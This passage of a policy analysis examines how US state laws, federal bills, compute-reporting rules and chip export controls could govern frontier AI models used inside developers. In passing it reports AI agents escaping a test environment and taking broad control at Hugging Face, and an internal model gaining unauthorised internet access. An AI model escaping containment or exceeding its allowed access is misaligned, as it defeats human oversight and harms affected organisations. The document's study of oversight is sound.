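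New York may be able to move faster because RAISE allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The office could perhaps ask for reports of escapes and near misses without waiting for the legislature. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois and California could then learn of an incident that a developer had reported only in New York. All three laws allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if the state recognises one. Congress could also override the state laws.

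## Bills in the US Congress that would reach models before release

Congress could fill several of the gaps that the three state laws leave. Its power over commerce lets it regulate developers in any state, so a company could not escape a national law by moving its headquarters to another state or by keeping a model away from its Manhattan staff.

Congress could also let federal inspectors into offices and data centres anywhere in the country, whereas Californian officials have no authority in a Texan data centre. The inspectors would often need a warrant. In *Marshall v Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required one for workplace safety inspections, with an exception for industries the government has long regulated closely. Federal agencies can also test a model against classified information, such as details of weapons design, which a state office would rarely be allowed to see.

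### The 2025 bill and the developer's "custody"

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) that September. Under the bill, the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons.

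The bill covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a large training run. The developer must then join the testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. These duties apply whether or not it plans to release the system.

The bill also forbids developers to deploy a system unless they have met those duties. To deploy means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Giving staff access does not count, so the ban never applies to a model that stays inside the company. It would not apply to an escaped agent either, because only an act by the developer counts as deployment.

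The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the duty to cooperate. A developer that refused to hand over an internal model's weights could owe more than $365 million after a year, even if it had released nothing. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only internally. They are right about the ban, but the fine could still apply to developers of those systems.

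A bigger weakness is that the test results have no legal consequences. A developer that cooperates may keep using a model, or release it, however badly the model does. The department would send the developer a report, recommend ways to contain the risks and, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill mentions licensing, monitoring of AI hardware and nationalisation as options. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also sets no security standard for the department's copies of the weights, which would be a new target for thieves.

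### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

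The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes much of its structure from the state laws, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the published framework and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It applies to any company operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or started training a frontier model. A developer is "large" if it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and "very large" if the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that spends billions but sells nothing would fall outside both categories, as it would under the state laws. But it would have to report serious incidents or face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the government could order it to stop.

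The bill would require a large developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, and it drops the troublesome word "extensively" from this requirement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would leave companies less room to write weak ones.

The rule on incidents is also broader. Developers would have to report loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack. If the compromised internal service that its staff discovered on 5 July also counted, a report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents began to escape. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not yet know a model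 was responsible.

Every large developer would need a yearly audit. Policy Gradients, a think tank's newsletter, explains that this audit would check only whether the company follows its framework, while a very large developer would also need an assessment of whether its safety practices are adequate. A licensed "independent verification organisation" would carry out this assessment at least every six months, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to cover internal use. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after an incident. The bill does not expressly allow officials to enter a laboratory themselves, so the government would depend on these organisations for most of its information.

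The standard in these bills is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer will usually have the best evidence about those benefits and a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. A company that expects its research model to help cure cancer could use that to justify a great deal of risk.

The bill's wording may also be open to challenge, because it covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". In *Jones v United States* (2000), an arson case about a private home, the Supreme Court read similar words to require active use for commercial purposes. An internal model that writes code for a product on sale would pass that test. A model still in training might not, although a court would probably hesitate to read the definition in a way that left the bill's express references to development without effect.

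### Who can stop a model, and on what evidence

The strongest power in the July text is the emergency order, through which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As under California's SB 53, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be foreseeable, material, and present or impending.

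The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination, without warning the company if time were too short. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by training a near copy.

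Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill that takes a different approach, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt the model.

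| | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Steps to start a training run above 10^26 operations; deployment for the ban | Starting a training run above 10^26 operations; further duties by revenue and spending | Periodic evaluation of a developer and its frontier models |
| Internal deployment | Duty to hand over materials applies; ban does not | Frameworks, reports, assessments and emergency orders all cover it | An order could block "use" as well as release |
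| Who evaluates | Department of Energy | Auditors; licensed organisations for very large developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom developers may pay |
| What the government must show to stop a model | That the developer has not cooperated; the model's risk is irrelevant | Imminent catastrophic risk; the secretary decides first and courts review later | Imminent catastrophic risk, to a federal judge |
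| State laws overridden | None | Catastrophic-risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Certain laws on disclosure and incident reporting |

The choice between a secretary and a judge matters most when events move quickly. OpenAI's agents gained broad control at Hugging Face in 13 hours. American judges can issue urgent orders within hours, but only if the government presents evidence, and it may have very little evidence about an internal model. Anthropic's evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, which does not help if the danger appears between assessments.

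There is still a respectable argument for involving a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary could shut down a company's most valuable model for weeks, and before a final order the company could bring only a constitutional claim in court. A government could misuse that power against a developer it disliked. Requiring a judge to rule within a day or two of a short emergency order would protect against this without delaying the first response, but neither text requires this.

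Safety advocates reacted badly to Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A milder version of this criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, since the emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

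Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Overriding the state laws

Congress can override state laws, and developers have long wanted one national rule instead of many. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

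The July text's override of state law was narrower but had no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws this provision targets. States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection, and their rules on children's safety. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls under none of the three subjects. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for violations.

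For internal models, this exchange of state rules for federal ones would have looked fairly good at first, because the federal duties were stronger on incidents, penalties and the power to stop a model. But the rules would have been harder to update later. New York's new office may be able to widen its reporting rules by regulation, but it could not have done so once Congress had preempted state law on the subject, and Congress rarely revisits a technical statute quickly.

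In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, not companies, to set binding standards, and they wanted mandatory independent examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

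By December their position on state laws had gained support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor two new competing bills override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### A waiting period before internal use

Neither the 2025 bill nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act would make a developer wait before using a new model. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give the developer time to look for faults before a new model could pass them on to its successor or tamper with the successor's training. If the model went on public sale during the wait, as Patel proposes, outsiders could look for faults too.

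If a 60-day wait had begun when Anthropic's staff received Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, it would have ended on 25 April, 18 days after the first partners got access. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a much longer requirement of three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model for internal research. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubts that public use would reveal what a model might do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. He considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

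The rule would need an exception for emergencies. If attackers were exploiting a flaw that only the newest model could find and repair, it would make no sense to keep that model idle. But a developer that had fallen behind a rival could describe almost any project as urgent, so the exception should probably require a regulator's permission for a specific task and a limited time.

A more serious objection is that the wait would also slow safety research. Developers use their best models to find weaknesses in their own defences. Lorica notes that OpenAI does this to test the isolation of its training environment, which it strengthened after an internal model gained limited internet access in September. Legislators could exempt safety work, but an experiment that makes a model easier to monitor may also make it more useful, and the company itself would classify it. Lorica similarly asks whether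 proposals to pause AI self-improvement would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline.

A developer that adjusts its models every day could also dispute when a "new" model exists and the waiting period begins. A waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, because developers would be expected to run such tests while they waited. Such a period is better suited to the slower danger that one flawed model helps build the next. Security requirements during training would do more against theft and escapes, and Lorica finds them the least controversial of the proposals. He also supports mandatory reports of serious incidents involving internal models and access to those models for independent evaluators, though he warns against repeating the problem with credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for the ratings.

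### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

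Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

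The two rivals to the revised FRONTIER Act appeared in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. As Hashim and colleagues explain, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. But that requirement would not by itself restrict a developer that uses a model internally without seeking to release it.

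The administration is also acting without Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop that demand much more easily than repeal a statute.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.

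## US reporting rules for large training runs and data centres

Congress is debating what to require of developers before release, but the federal government previously had one such rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training very large models and from anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips, whether or not they meant to release anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The three state laws and the main federal bills now use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

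The order relied on computing power because it is hard to hide and the machines that provide it are in a particular place, where some state has full authority to inspect them.

### The order's two triggers

One trigger for reporting was a large training run. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. This meant a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Nobody can measure those abilities before a model exists, so the order used training compute as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than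 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody had yet trained anything on it. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and its machines were in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

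Developers had to tell the government what training was under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But until the government published guidance on testing, they had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

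The reporting requirements applied whether or not a company released its model. If the order had still been in force in early 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to report its plans to train the model well before any employee could use it. But the order did not let the Commerce Department stop a training run or set a safety standard.

### A statute from the Korean War

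An executive order directs the government's own departments and cannot bind a company unless a statute supports it. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let the president steer industry towards defence needs. Section 705 lets the government demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. Wilful refusal can lead to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the act to get reports from the developers of the most powerful systems.

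Using an old statute saved time but left the rule open to challenge. Section 705 exists to help the government carry out the Defense Production Act, and Republican critics argued that Congress never meant it to be used to supervise commercial AI. The order's supporters could answer that a model able to break into military networks matters to national defence, whoever sells it. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide the question.

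### The proposals of 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed permanent quarterly reporting. A company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The proposal covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, so an American developer would have had to report a training run that large even if it took place in Norway.

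Under a separate proposal from January 2024, cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers renting American computing power and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to obtain similar information from foreign resellers. The order listed details for resellers to collect, including customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses from which they logged in. Biden based these duties on emergency powers over foreign transactions, citing a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity (message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*).

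Together the two proposals would have covered most large training runs with an American connection.

| Developer | Data centre in the United States | Data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| American | The developer reports the run; an American owner reports the cluster | The same |
| Foreign | An American cloud company reports the customer; an American owner reports the cluster | No report of the run, unless an American cloud company or its reseller supplies the computing power |

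Commerce had finalised neither proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order. Caputo observed in 2025 that many rules the order had called for stayed in place until the agencies withdrew them, but these two proposals had never been binding. In Executive Order 13984, issued on 19 January 2021, Trump himself had told Commerce to propose the identity checks, and revoking Biden's order did not cancel that instruction. The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act doesn't depend on Biden's order either, so a president could require the reports again without other legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

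### From chips to operations

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. A cluster of 100,000 therefore has a theoretical maximum of about 10^20, the level of the order's cluster trigger. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the developer achieves 40 per cent of the maximum, the calculation is:

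100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The smallest cluster that its owner had to report could thus train a reportable model in a month. A cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to complete the same run. Its owner would not have had to report it, but the developer would still have had to report the run.

These figures depend on the precision of the numbers the chips process. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips could reach 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a precision, so a company close to the threshold could have chosen the one that kept it below.

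### What a regulator could see of the run

Buying the chips creates sales and delivery records. The power use is even harder to conceal, because 100,000 H100s with their servers and cooling need roughly 150 megawatts, and the electricity company has to plan for a connection of that size. An inspector could tell from the fast links between the chips that the cluster was built for work that thousands of them do together. If the developer rents the machines, the data centre's operator also knows who is paying and for how many hours.

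A regulator could calculate from this that the cluster could complete at most about twelve training runs of 10^26 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. But it might have completed none, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. The pattern of power use can help indicate training, since chips that train one model together tend to speed up and pause together. However, other work can produce similar patterns, and a developer can smooth out the power use of its training runs.

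The regulator could not tell from the data centre what the model was for, what it could do or how it behaved. When OpenAI's agents began to escape from their test environment on 8 July 2026, an observer outside the data centre would probably have noticed nothing unusual about the chips, the power use or the customer. The order addressed part of this problem by requiring the developer to report its test results, but the government had to trust the developer's account. A quarterly report could also have arrived weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

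### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage that a forum user quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

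This is a serious problem for any law that uses 10^26 operations as the threshold for frontier models. Models trained with less compute would have fallen outside the order's interim test, and they fall outside the definition of a frontier model in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. A model trained with, say, 3 × 10^25 operations would still exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and the cluster in the example could train it in about nine days.

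Despite these figures, the threshold could still cover some important models. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that the figures are consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's most powerful models, such as Mythos. This is a guess, but the word "most" allows for it. Even if the threshold covered only Mythos, it would have covered the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic as a company would also have remained subject to the state laws, though many of their duties apply only to models above the threshold.

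Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation, so models of a given ability can eventually be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the EU's lower threshold. backslashN argues that this trend is a problem for some proposed international agreements, which assume that governments can safely let knowledge of better training methods spread because they will be monitoring every cluster large enough to use it. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough.

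### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

backslashN reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage that follows pre-training, so this stage would not explain the missing operations. The order would probably have counted this stage too, since it referred to the computing power used to train a model, without limiting this to pre-training.

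Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise from outside. Much of the work is running the model on practice tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A developer can also spread these tasks across machines in different places, which send back only the results. A regulator looking for thousands of tightly connected chips working in sync could miss a large part of the training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU and US thresholds and the UK's looser benchmarks and found that all of them ignore the computing power a model uses after training. In Ansari's illustration, a task that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try the problem many times. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model they have already trained.

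The US order covered planned training, and the EU's notification can be due before a run ends. Ansari therefore overstates the point in describing compute rules as imposing their duties once training is complete.

### Training across several sites

The order's cluster trigger applied only to machines in a single data centre. Suppose a developer has three sites, each with 40,000 H100s. Each site has a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so none is reportable under that trigger. Together, at 40 per cent utilisation, the three sites can reach 10^26 operations in 24 days.

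An American developer would still have had to report that run, because the order counted a model's training operations wherever they took place. A foreign developer renting the three sites might have avoided reporting. The order's interim test for foreign customers required both more than 10^26 operations and a single data centre above the cluster threshold, so a run split between sites would not have met it, even if one American cloud company owned all three.

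Large developers already train models across several data centres, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. The sites need fast connections to keep the training synchronised, which has so far favoured companies that control their own networks. Researchers have also developed methods that need much less communication. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used one to train a model with ten billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the order's threshold, so it does not show that the method works for frontier models.

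If the three sites were in three countries, each host state could inspect a third of the machines. A state that counted only the operations on its own territory would find about 3.3 × 10^25 and might conclude that the run was too small to matter. The states would have to exchange figures, or one of them would have to regulate the developer. The developer's home state is best placed to do that because it can demand the total from the company's head office.

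An American reporting rule does not cover a foreign developer using a foreign-owned cluster abroad. The US government has other means of influence in such cases, including licences for remote use of American chips and conditions that foreign hosts accept.

### Internal use on shared machines

Once a developer has trained a model, its employees can run it on the same machines that serve customers. Anthropic probably needed no new data centre to give its staff access to Mythos Preview, so a register of computing clusters would not have shown the change.

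Detecting internal use requires records of what a company's computers are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research to make models more capable, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for safety and other research. Most of the rest is used to screen for misuse or stands idle. A regulator that knew only the size of the cluster could not distinguish this company from one that used most of its computing power to serve customers.

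The underlying log would record the type of work, the user, the model, the chips and the hours, and would list internal use separately from service to outsiders, according to Dean and Larsen's longer version (2026). Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to expose a large hidden research programme, but might not expose a small group of rogue agents or three employees with a dangerous model, because neither needs much computing power by a frontier company's standards.

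Someone would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say the simplest reliable definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can spend the remaining computing power on safety and customers, but would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress. That preference is sensible for a disclosure rule but would do more harm under a cap, because safety research classed as capabilities research would have to compete for a limited allowance.

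Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures on how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. This makes reporting them more practical, but a company that discloses its figures voluntarily can stop doing so.

### Lower and changing thresholds

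The most direct reply to Kaplan's figures is to lower the threshold. Each tenfold reduction also brings in clusters a tenth of the size.

| Threshold | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 2.9 days | 10,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 1,000 |

Many companies and some universities can obtain 1,000 chips. Compute thresholds appealed to regulators because they covered only a few rich developers, and a threshold of 10^24 operations would lose much of that advantage. A short notification might be a reasonable burden at that level, but yearly audits would not.

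A regulator could also adjust the threshold regularly. The order told Commerce to do this as needed. California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures strengthen that objection. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26. According to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, SB 53 requires only a yearly recommendation to the legislature on whether to change its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

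Rules could also use a measure other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss generally means a more capable model, however efficiently the developer trained it. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that this one ignores reinforcement learning. Officials also couldn't estimate loss from a data centre's chips and running time, as they can with compute, because measuring it requires access to the model.

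### Duties on the company

A law can avoid choosing a model threshold by applying to a developer as a whole. A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed training above 10^26 operations as one of several measures of size, along with a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. The measure would have created a state commission with authority over companies that do substantial AI research in California (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The companies would also have had to control systems above a level of ability that the commission set.

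Tests based on capital and staff could cover a developer with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. A developer that met these tests would still meet them if it moved a training run to another country or found a way to train with fewer operations. But a small company could fine-tune a stolen or freely available model into a dangerous system without meeting any of them.

A duty on the company seems the better basis for regulating internal models, with compute as one way to find companies that the other tests miss. The duty can cover training, testing and internal use regardless of which building they happen in. However, it depends on the company having a presence in the state. A foreign developer that rents an American cluster may have none, which would leave the data centre's operator as the only party within the state's jurisdiction.

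### Duties on the data centre operator

Researchers have long proposed that cloud companies help supervise AI, much as banks help detect money laundering. Ansari cites Lennart Heim and colleagues, who propose that cloud companies keep records, verify customers' claims, protect models and enforce the rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing power within minutes, while a regulator might need days to obtain an order.

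California's SB 1047 would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's purpose and be able to shut down everything the customer was running. These duties would have applied before a model's release and to foreign customers, two of the hardest cases for laws that depend on a model being on the market. California dropped the duties in SB 53.

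Rules that require cloud companies to check their customers' identity and purpose work less well when the developer and the operator are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. When the companies are separate, the cloud company may hesitate to report a customer worth billions of dollars a year. It also cannot read the customer's code and data without threatening the confidentiality that customers pay for. A regulator could require only records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it would learn less from them.

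Supervising models in use would be harder still, because training customers are few and sign large contracts, while a model in service may receive millions of automated requests a day. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control this kind of use, and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products but that none was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself. The assessment relied mostly on one person's judgement, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty.

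### Where the proposals stand in 2026

The federal government now relies on companies to volunteer their models for review. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify, rather than the amount of compute used in training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That test could identify a dangerous model trained with too little compute to be covered by the 2023 order. But the review takes place before release to partners, so it does not obviously apply to a model that the developer keeps for itself. The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part.

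On 18 November, California's government recommended that the state set safety standards and require independent testing through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, which the legislature would have to act on, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The rules would apply mainly to the company's work and would not create a general register of where large clusters are. In the same week, Representative Trahan published the revised FRONTIER Act, which adds AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

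Outside the United States, the EU has the most developed compute threshold, but it applies based on a link to the European market, not the location of the chips. The UK's approach to frontier AI has no statutory threshold, according to Ansari. In 2024, the EU also adopted a reporting rule for data centres to track energy use. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each site's location, capacity and electricity consumption every year. A few hundred H100s are enough to reach that threshold, so European officials should already know where any site large enough for frontier training is. However, the rule does not require operators to report who is training a model there.

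## Export controls on chips and on remote computing

Since 19 November 2026, American export law has required many data centre operators outside the United States to find out who their customers are, at least when a customer may be Chinese. This goes further than the EU's energy reporting rule. The duty arises well before a model is released, often before it exists, and it binds companies with no staff or property in the United States. But the US government designed the rule to keep computing power from rivals, and it imposes no safety duty on the companies that get it.

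### How the controls work

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each controlled item has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

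The controls can apply to an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or an "in-country transfer", which means a change in an item's user or use within a foreign country. A data centre operator can therefore make a transfer without moving a chip, by using it to serve a different kind of customer.

The bureau can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. It presumes denial for some items and decides case by case for others. In January 2026 it moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip with the H100's speed but more memory, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the exporter declared. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote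 users in China, Russia and several other countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the total processing power of the exported chips also may not exceed half that of the chips the company ships to customers in the United States. These conditions cover the chips and their users but not the safety of the models that the users train.

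Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a manufacturer in Asia may build them into a server and ship it to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to this trade. It covers certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Every factory that can make leading AI chips depends on American machines and design software. American law therefore treats the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia as a re-export, and a later change of use in the Malaysian data centre as an in-country transfer. The legal obligations still apply after the owner sells the chip.

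### From selling chips to renting them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to all of China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing versions for the Chinese market that stayed just within the limits. A year later the bureau closed this and other loopholes in a package described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, or with a parent company headquartered there, wherever the chips are going. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

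In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. In January 2026 it relaxed its export policy on Nvidia's H200 chip.

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could usually rent chips that they could not buy. The bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This makes sense because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives the results of a calculation, but a developer has little need to own a chip to train a model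 on it.

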